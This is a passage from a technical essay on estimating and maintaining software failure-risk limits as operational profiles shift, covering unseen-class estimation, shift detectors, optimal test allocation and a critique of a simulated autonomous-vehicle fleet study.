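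To carry the upper end into the risk, let r_k be the estimated risk per demand within class k. The operator could replace every share with its upper end, but the s imaginary demands cannot be in every class at once. With 200 classes and 1,000 logged demands, the upper ends add up to 1.4. The worst case is to put all s in the class with the largest r_k, and *Imprecise Dirichlet Process with application to the hypothesis test* (2014) derives its upper and lower expectations in the same way, by concentrating the prior on a single point. The upper estimate of the risk is therefore

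(m_1 r_1 + … + m_K r_K + s × largest r_k) / (M + s),

where K is the number of classes. In the five-class example, Laplace's rule gives class 3 an estimated failure probability of 1/8 after its six tests. With severity 1 and 1,000 logged demands in the old proportions, the overall estimate is 0.00158 if the operator takes the observed shares at face value and 0.00182 with the worst placement.

Both ends of the interval are posterior means, so the true share can lie outside it. A confidence bound requires a confidence limit on every share. One way to get these limits is to divide the 5% error probability equally between the shares and the tests. The shares then get 2.5% in total, or 0.5% for each of the five. At that level, two sightings in 1,000 demands give an upper limit of 0.93% on class 3's share. Since ln(1/0.025) is about 3.7, the short formula gives a bound of 0.0093/6 × 3.7, or 0.0057.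 With the same tests and an exactly known profile, the bound was 0.001. With 100,000 logged demands in the same proportions, it would be about 0.0015.

### Classes that have not appeared yet

A class that has not been observed has an estimated share of zero. It therefore adds nothing to the calculated risk and receives no tests when tests are allocated by share, even though the operator knows least about such classes. Haensel and colleagues acknowledge that unforeseen events correspond to these classes in their model.

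For a class already on the list that has not been seen in M demands, the imprecise Dirichlet model gives an upper probability of s/(s + M), or 0.0020 after 1,000 demands with s = 2. This is below the 95% confidence limit of about 0.0030 for the same case. *A robust Bayesian approach to modelling epistemic uncertainty in common-cause failure models* (2013) likewise concludes that the model with s = 2 learns too fast from zero counts.

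A different method estimates the combined share of all unseen classes, even if nobody has listed them. According to *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022), it goes back to I. J. Good and Alan Turing's work on the Enigma cipher in the Second World War. The *Good–Turing estimate* is

unseen share ≈ number of classes seen exactly once / number of demands seen.

This works because a demand picked at random from the log belongs to a class missing from the rest of the log only if that class was seen exactly once. The formula gives the probability of picking such a demand. If the fleet logs 10,000 independent demands in a new city and 30 classes appear exactly once, the estimated unseen share is 0.3%. If nobody has tested any of the unseen classes, the worst case adds 0.003 to the failure probability, which is three times a limit of 0.001.

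The estimate depends on how the operator counts. If a sharp turn lasts several planning steps and each step is counted, its class appears several times in a row. Hardly any class is then seen exactly once, so the estimate is close to zero however much remains unseen. Counting each manoeuvre once avoids this. The operator also has to leave out demands from the old city. Finally, the operator needs a way of classifying demands that can recognise a new class, so a fixed set of k-means centres is unsuitable.

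The formula gives only the total probability of unseen outcomes. *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* points out that results of this kind do not give the probability of each unseen outcome, so the operator cannot use them to decide where to test. With an ontology, the operator can list combinations that have not occurred and derive each one's share of the total from the frequencies of its parts.

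### Changes that class counts miss

Each class's share of demands can stay the same while the demands within a class become harder. For example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues grouped two question sets under "reasoning": yes/no questions from BoolQ and reading comprehension questions from school exams in RACE-H. GPT-4o answered about 91% of the BoolQ questions correctly and 55% of the RACE-H questions. If RACE-H's share of reasoning tasks grows from 10% to 90%, GPT-4o's success rate on those tasks falls from 87% to 59%. An operator who counted only "reasoning" and "coding" tasks would miss this shift. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored about 90% on BoolQ and 84% on RACE-H, so the same shift would lower its success rate only from 89% to 85%.

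Such a change also makes the old test results less relevant. Six hundred successful sharp turns on dry roads are weak evidence about sharp turns on ice, even if both belong to class 3.

The correct answer for the same input can also change. Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025), in *WATCH*, use the example of a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection, from patient records. If a new microbe makes children much sicker than before, the correct prediction for the same records changes. Dividing the inputs into classes, however finely, would not reveal this.

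Finer classes help against harder demands within a class, but they require more data. Mazzetto's noise term √(k/r) stays constant only if the log grows in proportion to the number of classes. A fixed number of tests also leaves fewer for each class. With the minimum of three tests per class at 95% confidence, an operator who wants to be ready for growth in any of 10,000 classes needs at least 30,000 tests.

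Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, measured how quickly data become sparse as classes of use are divided more finely. They first divided 1,533 five-second recordings from body-worn motion sensors into 14 activities. Adding six ranges of sensor tilt produced 44 classes that occurred, and also adding three levels of movement intensity produced 78 of a possible 252. Each refinement raised the share of use in classes with too few recordings. With a still finer division, about 95% of use was in classes with fewer than five recordings. The figure was similar for 275 hospital admissions classified by diagnosis.

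The 95% depends heavily on how finely the paper divides the data, since with fine enough classes every recording would be alone in its class. It is also calculated from observed shares, which give unseen classes no weight, so it is not a Good–Turing estimate, although the paper presents its framework as one. The figures are still a useful warning to anyone who plans to count every combination of conditions.

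Wiesbrock recommends modelling the operational profile as finely as possible, which is reasonable when outside statistics supply the frequencies. An operator who relies on counts has to use coarser classes. It makes sense to split a class when the system's failure rate probably differs between the parts and the log contains enough examples of each. Dong, Huang and colleagues, in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, go further and treat the profile of a classifier as a distribution over its whole input space. They combine this distribution with evidence on how often the classifier errs within small regions around individual inputs, so each region can contribute an error rate rather than a single pass or fail.

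### Shift detectors

A detector can look for changes without dividing demands into classes. Prinster and colleagues start with a set of earlier demands whose correct answers are known. For each new demand, they measure the error, meaning how far the prediction was from the correct answer. They then calculate what fraction of the errors, including the new one and those on the earlier demands, are at least as large as the new one. If nothing has changed, this fraction, called a *conformal p-value*, is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Small values become more common after a harmful change.

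The method accumulates the evidence as if it were betting on the next value. A bet on small values multiplies the stake by 1.5 − p, where p is the conformal p-value. A value of 0.01 multiplies the stake by 1.49, and a value of 0.9 multiplies it by 0.6. If nothing has changed, no betting strategy can be expected to make money, and an alarm set to sound when the stake has grown a hundredfold has at most a 1% chance of ever sounding, however long the monitoring runs. Twelve values of 0.01 in a row would be enough to trigger it.

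An ordinary detector of this kind would also react to harmless changes, such as more young adults among the patients. Prinster and colleagues therefore give more weight to earlier demands that resemble the current inputs, so the method adapts to mild shifts. They also run a second detector on the inputs alone. If only the main detector raises an alarm, this suggests that the correct answers have changed. If both do, the new inputs are probably too different from the earlier data for the weighting to compensate.

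The main detector needs correct answers from operation, which an operator could also use to check the risk limit directly. The second detector does not need them, and an operator could run it inside a single class to look for changes that do not show up in the counts. The 1% guarantee covers only false alarms, and correlated planning steps would invalidate it, so a vehicle operator would have to thin the data first. A year without an alarm does not establish any upper bound on risk, because a change may be too small or too rare to detect. Pal and colleagues add that a shift test can correctly report no change while much of the use still falls in classes with very little data.

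## Computing additional tests from an estimated risk

Once the operator has updated the class shares, the next step is to work out whether the existing tests still support the required limit and, if not, how many to add and in which classes. Haensel and colleagues do this with an estimate of the risk. They apply Laplace's rule to each class separately, so a class that has passed t tests without a failure gets an estimated failure probability of 1/(2 + t). They then weight these estimates by the profile:

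estimated risk = sum over hazards e and classes i of λ_e × ε_e × p_i / (2 + t_ei).

As before, λ_e is the probability that a demand brings hazard e, and ε_e is the severity. The symbol t_ei denotes the number of failure-free tests of hazard e in class i, for example simulated tyre blowouts during sharp turns. Miller, Morell and colleagues (1992), in *Estimating the probability of failure when testing reveals no failures*, had earlier combined random test results with information about the input distribution and prior assumptions about the software.

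Before release, the developers run enough tests to bring this sum down to the required limit UB. After release, the shares p_i change and the operator has to recalculate the sum.

### The loop and its three strategies

In each cycle, the operator collects new demands from the fleet, updates the profile, and recalculates the estimated risk from the new shares and the existing tests. The operator then runs additional tests and stores the new profile for the next cycle. Haensel and colleagues offer three strategies for deciding how many tests to run.

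The *limit strategy* runs additional tests only if the estimated risk exceeds UB, and only as many as are needed to bring it back down. It needs few tests while the use is stable, but a cycle in which the use changes sharply can require any number of them. The *budget strategy* runs the same number of tests in every cycle and places them where they reduce the estimated risk most. The amount of testing is predictable, but the risk can exceed UB if the use changes faster than the tests accumulate. The *combined strategy* runs the fixed number of tests first, then adds more if the estimated risk still exceeds UB. Tests from cycles in which the use changes little then provide some margin for later changes.

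Even the limit strategy restores the limit only at the end of a cycle, so if the fleet keeps driving during the tests, it does so at the higher estimated risk.

### Why tests follow the square root of the share

To find the cheapest set of tests, take a single hazard with λ × ε = 1, so that the estimated risk is simply the estimated probability of failure on demand. Laplace's rule works like adding two imaginary tests to each class, one passed and one failed. Let a_i = 2 + t_i be the *padded count* of class i, its real tests plus those two. The task is to make a_1 + … + a_m as small as possible while

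p_1/a_1 + p_2/a_2 + … + p_m/a_m = UB.

The method of *Lagrange multipliers* handles such a problem by adding the constraint to the quantity being minimised, multiplied by an unknown number μ:

(a_1 + … + a_m) + μ × (p_1/a_1 + … + p_m/a_m − UB).

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to every a_i is zero, which gives 1 − μ p_i / a_i² = 0. Each padded count is therefore √μ × √p_i. Writing c for √μ and inserting this into the constraint gives

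2 + t_i = c × √p_i, with c = (√p_1 + … + √p_m) / UB.

The solution is a true minimum because the functions involved are convex. With several hazards, 2 + t_ei is proportional to √(λ_e × ε_e × p_i), so it is half as large for a hazard whose product λ_e × ε_e × p_i is a quarter as large.

The square root arises because each additional test in a class lowers the estimated risk by less than the one before. One more test in class i lowers it by about p_i / (2 + t_i)². If this reduction were larger in one class than in another, the tester could lower the risk by moving a test from the second class to the first. The best allocation therefore makes the reductions equal, so 2 + t_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. A class that is 100 times as common as another gets only ten times the padded count 2 + t_i.

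Rare classes thus get more tests than they would if tests followed the profile. This also affects which faults the tests are likely to find. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) compares testing in proportion to use with giving every class the same number of tests. It shows that, for a fault confined to one class, equal numbers work better if the class is much rarer than average, and testing in proportion to use works better if it is much more common. The square-root rule gives an allocation between these two.

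### An example with three classes

Suppose the limit is 0.001 and the three classes make up 90%, 9% and 1% of use. The square roots of the shares are 0.949, 0.3 and 0.1, which add up to 1.349, so c is 1,349. The padded counts are 1,279.5, 404.6 and 134.9. After subtracting two from each and rounding up, the classes need 1,278, 403 and 133 tests, 1,814 in total. The estimated risk is

0.90/1,280 + 0.09/405 + 0.01/135 = 0.000703 + 0.000222 + 0.000074 = 0.000999.

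Rounding up the number of tests in every class gives one more test than necessary, because the estimate is still just under 0.001 with 1,277 tests in the first class. Haensel and colleagues include a rounding procedure to find such unnecessary tests.

The 95% confidence bound is less favourable. The short formula of Bishop and Povyakalo gives 0.0021 for these 1,814 tests, about twice the estimate.

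Allocating tests in proportion to the profile would have required about 2,930 tests. The square-root allocation requires far fewer, but it is tailored to one profile. The tester could instead run 998 tests in each class, or 2,994 in total, which is 1,180 more than the square-root allocation. Each class would then have an estimated failure probability of 0.001, as would any mixture of the three, so the estimate would hold after any later shift among these classes.

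The number of tests also depends on how finely the assessor divides the demands into classes. The minimum total is (√p_1 + … + √p_m)² / UB − 2m. With a limit of 0.001, this is 998 tests for a single class, 2,994 for three equally common classes and 199,600 for 200 equally common classes, the number in Haensel and colleagues' vehicle example. The total grows even if the system is identical, because every class starts with an estimated failure probability of one half and successful tests in one class don't lower the estimate in another.

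Tunctürk and colleagues link the classes through a set of priors with parameters common to all classes. Two of their language models, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL-3B, each passed all 20 runs on substances with a single hazard statement. Laplace's rule would give both an estimated failure probability of 1/22, or 0.045. With the linked priors, the upper estimates differ, at 0.076 for GPT-5-mini and 0.137 for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, because Qwen2.5-VL-3B failed 30 of 70 runs on the other substances and GPT-5-mini failed none. This seems more reasonable than treating the two records as equivalent, but it makes the allocation harder to calculate because a test in one class changes the estimates in the others.

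### The same tests under a new profile

Now suppose the use moves to 60%, 30% and 10%. With the tests unchanged, the estimated risk is

0.60/1,280 + 0.30/405 + 0.10/135 = 0.000469 + 0.000741 + 0.000741 = 0.00195,

almost twice the limit. One more test in the third class would reduce this by about 15 times as much as one in the first.

Haensel and colleagues calculate the additional tests as follows. They give no tests to classes whose share fell or stayed the same, and work out how much risk those classes still contribute. Here the first class contributes 0.000469, which leaves 0.000531 for the other two. They then apply the square-root rule to the remaining classes, with the remaining allowance in place of UB:

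c = (√0.30 + √0.10) / 0.000531 = 1,626.

The new padded counts are 890.7 for the second class and 514.3 for the third. Subtracting the existing 405 and 135 tests and rounding up gives 486 and 380 additional tests, 866 in total. These bring the estimated risk down to 0.9996 × 10⁻³. Including the original tests, the total is now 2,680. Starting from scratch under the new profile would have taken 2,679, so hardly any of the earlier testing was wasted.

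The loop has to recalculate the risk because the amount of change does not reliably show its effect on risk. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses the same moved share d to measure change in the workload of deployed robots, and states that d is not a measure of risk. In the three-class example, moving 10% of use from the first class to the third raises the estimate from 0.0010 to 0.0017, while moving it to the second raises the estimate only to 0.0012. If the first class instead takes over all use of the second and third, which is also 10%, the estimate drops to 0.0008. An operator who reacted only to the moved share would treat all three cases alike, although the last one needs no tests.

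### Where the published shortcuts fail

Adding no tests for classes whose share fell works for the move to 60%, 30% and 10%, but it does not always give the fewest additional tests. The table compares the published calculation with the true minimum, starting from the original 1,278, 403 and 133 tests in each case.

| New profile | Estimated risk before additional tests | Additional tests by the published calculation | Fewest additional tests |
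|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.00195 | 0, 486, 380 (total 866) | 0, 486, 380 (total 866) |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.00161 | 0, 129, 399 (total 528) | 86, 78, 348 (total 512) |
| 0.91, 0.02, 0.07 | 0.00128 | −57, 0, 205 | 0, 0, 158 (total 158) |

When the class shares are 80%, 10% and 10%, the first class is less common than before but still contributes 0.000625 to the estimated risk. The shortcut does not reduce this contribution, so the whole reduction must come from the other two classes, where the last tests lower the risk very little. Running 86 tests in the first class reduces the total number of tests by 16. Careful rounding would reduce the published total to 527, so the real difference is about 3%.

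The shortcut can waste far more tests when a very rare class becomes more common. Suppose a system has two classes with shares of 99.99% and 0.01%. A risk limit of 0.001 then requires 1,008 tests in the common class and 9 in the rare one. If the rare class grows to 1% of use, the shortcut requires 494 additional tests, all in that class. The fewest that would suffice is 178, with 80 in the common class and 98 in the rare one. The difference is so large because the common class already takes up 98% of the allowed risk, which leaves almost none of it for the rare class.

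In the table's last row, the published calculation gives −57 additional tests for the first class. That class has become slightly more common, so the shortcut includes it in the new allocation, but it already has 57 more tests than the allocation calls for. The operator cannot recover the cost of those tests. Treating −57 as zero and running the 205 tests in the third class would keep the risk below the limit, but 158 are enough.

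The published formula for the budget strategy has a different problem, which is that it divides new tests among the classes that became more common without counting the tests those classes already have. If the operator can run 90 more tests after the class frequencies change to 60%, 30% and 10%, the formula puts 58 in the second class and 32 in the third. This lowers the estimated risk from 0.00195 to 0.00172. But the second class already has 403 tests and the third only 133. Putting all 90 in the third class lowers the estimate to 0.00165, a reduction about a quarter larger.

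The problem gets worse in the next cycle, when the loop compares the shares with those of the previous cycle. Suppose the operator followed the formula and the next log shows shares of 60.1%, 30.0% and 9.9%, a difference that could easily be noise. Only the first class has grown, so the formula assigns all 90 of the next tests to it. This class is already the best tested, and the tests reduce the estimated risk by only 0.00003, compared with 0.00021 if they had been run in the third class.

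### The corrected rule

All these problems disappear if the calculation uses the tests already done and ignores whether a share went up or down. No class can end up with fewer tests than it has now, so the optimisation needs a minimum for each class. The *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions* extend Lagrange's method to constraints of this kind. For a class above its minimum, they require the gain from another test to equal a value common to all such classes. For a class at its minimum, the gain may be smaller. In terms of padded counts, the result is

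new 2 + t_i = the larger of the present 2 + t_i and c × √p'_i,

where p'_i is the new share and c is the same for every class. For the limit strategy, the operator chooses c so that the estimated risk equals UB. For the budget strategy, c makes the additional tests add up to the budget. With several hazards, the rule treats each combination of hazard and class separately and uses √(λ_e × ε_e × p'_i).

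To find which classes need additional tests, the operator can divide each class's current padded count by the square root of its new share and add tests only where the result is below c. After the move to 60%, 30% and 10%, c is 1,626 and the results are 1,652, 739 and 427, so the first class needs no additional tests. Under 80%, 10% and 10%, c is 1,527 and the results are 1,431, 1,281 and 427, so every class needs additional tests.

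The threshold depends on which classes the operator raises, so finding it takes a few passes. For the budget of 90 tests, the padded counts must add up to 1,910. Dividing this total among all three classes by the square-root rule would give the first class 903, fewer than the 1,280 it has. The operator therefore keeps that class at 1,280 and divides the remaining 630 between the other two. This would give the second class 399, fewer than the 405 it has, so it stays at 405. The third class gets the remaining 225, so it receives all 90 additional tests.

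Survey statisticians developed this kind of calculation to divide a limited number of interviews among groups of a population. Wójciak (2022), in *Another Solution for Some Optimum Allocation Problem*, proves that the repeated passes find the best allocation when every group has a minimum, and that the number of passes is at most one more than the number of groups. The budget strategy is this calculation with each class's present padded count as its minimum. Wójciak also allows costs to differ between groups, so if a test in one class costs four times as much as elsewhere, that class's target padded count is halved.

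The limit strategy becomes the same kind of problem if the operator divides up the allowed risk instead of the tests. Each class's contribution to the risk can then be at most its present value, since additional tests that pass cannot raise it. Wesołowski, Wieczorkowski and Wójciak (2021), in *Optimality of the recursive Neyman allocation*, prove that a similar procedure is optimal when the classes have maximums instead of minimums. The operator first divides UB among all the classes. Any class whose calculated contribution exceeds its present one keeps its present contribution, and the operator divides the rest of UB among the other classes.

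Both procedures give fractional numbers of tests. In experiments with 507 and 969 groups, Wesołowski and colleagues found that rounding made the survey estimate practically as precise as the best whole-number solution did. For a small system, the operator can also place tests one at a time, each in the class where it reduces the estimated risk most. This gives the best whole-number allocation for a fixed budget, because each further test in a class reduces the estimated risk by less than the one before. If the operator stops as soon as the estimate reaches the limit UB, this method also gives the smallest whole number of additional tests needed to meet it.

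Some classes may also have a maximum, for instance if only 400 recordings of icy bends exist. *Recursive Neyman Algorithm for Optimum Sample Allocation under Box Constraints* (2023) shows that a naive extension of the procedure to this case can give the wrong answer, and provides a correct one.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula 1/(2 + t) holds only for classes without failures. One failure among the 133 tests in the third class would double its estimate, and the allocation would have to take the failures into account.

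Haensel and colleagues also assume that every input within a class is equally likely to cause a failure, so it does not matter which inputs the tester picks. In practice, the choice often matters a great deal. Zhao and colleagues point out that testers of autonomous vehicles usually choose scenarios within a class by a method they consider more efficient, such as an optimisation algorithm that searches for difficult cases. If the failure probability varies within the class, the tester should draw inputs as often as they occur in use or re-weight the results. Otherwise, 133 easy sharp turns would count as much as 133 typical ones.

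The formula multiplies λ_e by p_i, which assumes that a hazard is equally likely in every class. Tyre blowouts may well be more common at high speed or on rough roads. Suppose the third class makes up 1% of driving but 10% of blowouts, and the remaining blowouts are divided among the other classes in proportion to their use. The estimated risk from the original 1,814 tests is then 0.0016 instead of 0.0010, although the operational profile has not changed. The operator can correct for this by replacing p_i with the share of blowouts that occur in class i, but estimating that share takes a long time because blowouts are rare.

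Bursting tyres hundreds of times on public roads would be unsafe, so the tests take place in a simulator, where failures may be less likely than on a real road. More simulated tests make the estimate of the simulated failure probability more precise, but they do not reduce the difference between simulation and reality. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with a vehicle that has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated scenarios (2.25%). They want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by at most two percentage points, but their calculation gives only 83%. Another 2,000 simulated scenarios raise this to 91%, but exceeding 95% requires a better simulator.

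They then run 50,000 scenarios in the improved simulator and get a rate of 2.83%, with a 95% interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. The rate measured on the road, 3.4%, lies outside this interval. The road rate is imprecise because it comes from 500 scenarios, so the difference does not prove that the simulator is wrong. But the interval describes only the simulator, and an operator who used it as the vehicle's near-miss rate on the road would be far too confident. The comparison is even harder for rare failures, because a small road sample will usually contain none.

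An operator could allow for the simulator's error by subtracting it from UB before calculating the number of tests. If the real failure probability may be up to 0.0005 higher than the simulated one, the original profile requires about 3,630 tests instead of 1,814. If the possible difference is 0.001 or more, no number of simulated tests can support a UB of 0.001.

The tests count only for the software they were run on. If the developers retrain the vehicle's perception network when the use moves to 60%, 30% and 10%, they cannot add 866 tests to the old 1,814 unless they can argue that the earlier results still apply. Otherwise, they need to run all 2,679 tests on the retrained network.

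## A simulated vehicle fleet that moves to a second city

Haensel and colleagues tried their three strategies on a simulated fleet that starts in Lübeck, Germany, and later also drives in Chandigarh, India. They wanted to know whether additional tests could keep the estimated risk below a fixed limit as the mix of driving situations changed.

### The two cities

Both street maps came from OpenStreetMap, and cars drove through them in a 3D physics simulator, one after another. A program picked destinations from a list at random, and a route planner found the shortest path. The planning layer adjusted its limits on speed and acceleration to the surroundings. The tests targeted the layer below, which steered by *pure pursuit*, a hand-written method that aims the car at a point slightly ahead on its path. The tested component was therefore not learned, although the risk calculation would be the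 same for a neural network.

The cars covered more than 6,334 kilometres and produced about 1.27 million records for the 200 demand classes. The share of a city's records in each class served as that city's true profile.

To simulate the move, Haensel and colleagues drew a new sample of records in every cycle. At first all the records came from Lübeck, then the proportion from Chandigarh rose to one half and stayed there, because the scenario is a fleet that expands into a second city and pools all its data. The estimated risk is a weighted sum of the class shares, so if the tests are unchanged, the estimate for an equal mix lies exactly midway between the estimates for the two cities. A complete move to Chandigarh would therefore have been a harder case, with twice the increase in estimated risk.

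The only hazard was a tyre blowout, with severity 1, and the limit on the estimated risk was 0.0001. The fleet started with about 1.8 million tests.

### Results of the three strategies

With the limit strategy, which adds tests only when the estimate exceeds the limit, the fleet needed almost no additional tests while it stayed in Lübeck and its profile fluctuated slightly. The number of additional tests rose sharply when data from Chandigarh arrived, then fell as the mix of data from the two cities settled. The total number of tests over time followed roughly the same curve as the distance between the current profile and the original one.

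The budget strategy added 200 tests per cycle, about 0.01% of the initial number. The estimated risk rose more slowly than without them, but it eventually crossed the limit. Haensel and colleagues were struck by how much so few tests achieved, and stressed the importance of placing them well. The formula also shows that placement matters. If the profile is stable and the tests already follow the square-root rule, another 200 tests lower the estimate by only 0.01%. But suppose a class made up 0.01% of driving in Lübeck, where the rule would give it about 1,340 tests, and then grew to 1%. Adding 200 tests there would lower the estimate by about 1% of the limit, almost 90 times as much. Poor placement may also partly explain why the estimate crossed the limit, since the published budget formula does not account for the tests that each class already has. The published curves do not show whether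 the corrected rule would have done better.

The combined strategy kept the estimate below the limit throughout. The estimate was lower than under the budget strategy, and the combined strategy reacted more strongly in the cycles where the risk rose fastest.

The limit and combined strategies both add tests until the formula gives a value below the limit. Because the formula assumes that every test passes, they always stay within the limit, so their doing so here is not really an experimental finding. Haensel and colleagues left out the risk curve for the limit strategy because it was a straight line. The experiment does show how the need for tests varies over time, and that a fixed budget can be too small during a move.

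### The blowout rate does not fit the number of tests

The stated inputs would not have required any tests. With one blowout in 16,278 kilometres, the probability that a planning step brings a blowout is about 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. Before any testing, Laplace's rule puts the failure probability in every class at one half. The estimated risk is then

½ × 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ × 1 = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷,

which is about 650 times below the limit of 0.0001. Even a car that crashed at every blowout would be well within it. The limit is also implausibly loose if it refers to planning steps, since it would allow an accident every 50 kilometres.

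The figure of 1.8 million makes sense if the hazard weight λ × ε was 1 instead of 3.1 × 10⁻⁷. The smallest sufficient number of tests is then

10,000 × (√p_1 + … + √p_200)² − 400.

The squared sum is at most 200, which it reaches when all the classes are equally common, so the formula gives at most 1,999,600 tests. A total of 1.8 million corresponds to a squared sum of 180, which means a fairly even profile. With a hazard weight below about 0.9, no profile over 200 classes could require that many tests. So if the initial number of tests came from the published formula, the calculation must have left out the blowout rate.

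The risk figures are therefore probabilities of an accident given a blowout, and the limit allows one accident in 10,000 blowouts. At the stated blowout rate, this is one accident in about 163 million kilometres, or 3.1 × 10⁻¹¹ per planning step. Meeting this much stricter limit took 1.8 million tests.

The comparison of the strategies still holds. With a single hazard, λ × ε multiplies every term of the estimated risk, so multiplying the limit by the same number changes neither the best allocation nor the cycles in which the estimate exceeds the limit. This would not be true with several hazards, because the weights also determine how the tests are divided between them.

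The blowout rate would have been a weak input anyway. It comes from *Evaluation of Passenger Car Tire Failure in Saudi Arabia* (2011), a ten-month field study of eight tyre brands, four chosen for their high failure rates and four for their low ones. Haensel and colleagues report that one blowout occurred in 16,278 kilometres, and only because of an accident. They treat this as the highest possible rate, but a single event over that distance is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a rate 4.7 times as high. There is also little reason to expect the same rate in Lübeck.

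The 1.8 million tests correspond to a squared sum of 180, which is possible only if at least about 180 of the 200 classes occurred in Lübeck. Chandigarh can therefore have introduced few completely new classes. A single new class with no tests that made up 0.1% of the new mix would have added 0.0005 to the estimate, five times the limit.

### Why 200 classes make the estimate so high

If N = 1.8 million tests without a failure matched the operational profile, they would support a 95% upper confidence bound of 3.0/N, or 0.0000017. Laplace's rule, applied separately to 200 classes, gives an estimate of about 200/N, or 0.00011, which is 67 times the upper bound. With a single class, the estimate would be only a third of the bound.

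If the tests match the use, every class adds the same amount to the estimate, whether it is common or rare. A class with n_i failure-free tests gets a failure probability of about 1/n_i. Since n_i is then p_i × N, the class contributes p_i/n_i = 1/N. With 200 classes, the contributions add up to 200/N.

The confidence bound does not grow in this way because it uses the whole test record at once. At 95% confidence, the sum of n_i × q_i over all classes can be at most about 3.0. If every class had the failure probability that Laplace's rule assigns to it, the sum would be about 200. The chance of passing all the tests would then be about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, so the tests practically rule out a car that is as bad as the estimate in every class.

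The estimate stays high because of the prior, which much of the testing serves to overcome. Haensel and colleagues describe the uniform prior as uninformative and conservative. It does express great uncertainty about a single class, but 200 independent uniform priors imply a very definite belief about the whole system, because high and low values average out. If the classes are equally common, the assessor is 95% sure before testing that the car fails on between 46% and 54% of blowouts. The prior probability that it meets the limit of 0.0001 is about 10⁻⁷¹⁵, compared with 10⁻⁴ under a single uniform prior.

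The table shows the effect for equally common classes.

| Number of classes | 95% range for the overall failure probability before testing | Estimate after 1.8 million failure-free tests | Tests needed for an estimate of 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.025 to 0.975 | 0.00000056 | 9,998 |
| 20 | 0.37 to 0.63 | 0.000011 | 199,960 |
| 200 | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.00011 | 1,999,600 |
| 2,000 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.0011 | 19,996,000 |

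A 95% confidence bound of 0.0001 requires 29,956 matched tests in every row. Splitting each of 200 classes into ten would raise the estimated risk tenfold, even though the operator would have no new information about the car.

*Aggregation Error in Bayesian Analysis of Reliability Systems* describes disagreement between detailed and overall Bayesian analyses as almost inevitable, and treats the more detailed analysis as the more accurate one. That is reasonable when the detailed analysis uses real knowledge about the parts, but here it adds only 199 more uniform priors.

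A different prior can remove the effect, but it needs its own justification. If the prior is a *beta distribution*, which has two adjustable parameters, a and b, Strigini and Littlewood give the estimate after t failure-free tests as a/(a + b + t). The uniform prior has a = b = 1. Setting a to 1/200 in each of 200 classes, and leaving b at 1, brings the overall estimate back to about 1/N. But the assessor would then have to believe, before any testing, that each class's failure probability has a 95.5% chance of being below 0.0001. Strigini and Littlewood say that no prior definitively represents complete ignorance, and suggest checking how much the predictions vary among plausible priors. In this experiment, they would vary by a factor of about 200.

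Laplace's rule is also not a safe substitute for a confidence bound, even though its estimate is high here. The margin depends on having plenty of tests in every class, and a change of use can remove that margin. In the earlier five-class example, a class with six tests grew to 10.2% of use. Laplace's rule then gives an overall estimate of 0.014, while the exact 95% bound is 0.040.

Some later methods use far more than 200 classes. *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers* (2021) divides the input space of its running example into 62,500 cells (250 × 250). With a uniform prior in each cell and equal shares, reaching an estimate of 0.0001 would take about 625 million tests. The paper instead estimates an error rate within each cell and calculates a variance so that the overall figure reflects the uncertainty about these rates.

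### Whether the true risk stayed below the limit

Haensel and colleagues acknowledge that they derived risk from other quantities and did not measure it. The curves follow from the class shares and the test counts. The paper reports no blowout test results, and the calculation needs none because it assumes that every test passes. None of the three strategies includes a step for handling a failed test. So the experiment shows that the loop can control an estimate of risk, but not that it keeps accidents below a limit.

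Planting faults in the controller would have been a direct check. Suppose the car loses control in one blowout in 1,000 within the class that grew from 0.01% to 1% of driving. The 1,340 tests from Lübeck would miss this fault 26% of the time. After the move, it would cause an accident in one blowout in 100,000, which is a tenth of the limit. An experimenter could plant many faults of different sizes in different classes and count how often the true risk exceeded the limit while the estimate was still below it. This could also show whether additional tests find the faults that matter after a move, and how well the loop works when failures cluster inside a class.

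Haensel and colleagues published their procedures, models and data, but there seems to be no published replication. Tunctürk and colleagues come closer to a comparison with observed failures. They first calculated a range of 0.036 to 0.062 for the three voting language models from the models' separate test records. They then fitted the same kind of model to the votes, in which one of 90 runs had failed, and got 0.012 to 0.050. The ranges overlap, and the calculated one is more pessimistic. However, both come from the same runs, so the comparison checks consistency but doesn't test predictions of new failures. The mix of substances also stayed the same throughout.

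The estimate can also depend heavily on what counts as a test. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each of the nine substances as one test, instead of counting each of the ten runs per substance, the highest estimate for the best model, GPT-5-mini, rose from 0.036 to 0.335, although the model had never failed. An operator with 1.8 million simulated blowouts would face the same problem if many were near-copies of the same few manoeuvres.

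## Additional tests that preserve a confidence bound

The estimated risk can meet the limit while the true risk exceeds it. An operator who wants stronger assurance can add tests until a 95% confidence bound meets the limit instead. Bishop and Povyakalo's short formula puts that bound at the largest p_i / n_i multiplied by ln(1/α). It stays at or below UB if every class has enough failure-free tests:

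n_i ≥ p_i × ln(1/α) / UB.

With a limit of 0.001 and 95% confidence, ln(1/α) / UB is 2,996, so a class that makes up 10% of use needs 300 tests. The operator subtracts the tests the class already has and runs the rest. Extra tests in one class cannot make up for a shortage in another, so there is nothing to optimise. If the limit applies to risk instead of failure probability, the operator replaces p_i with λ_e × ε_e × p_i for each hazard.

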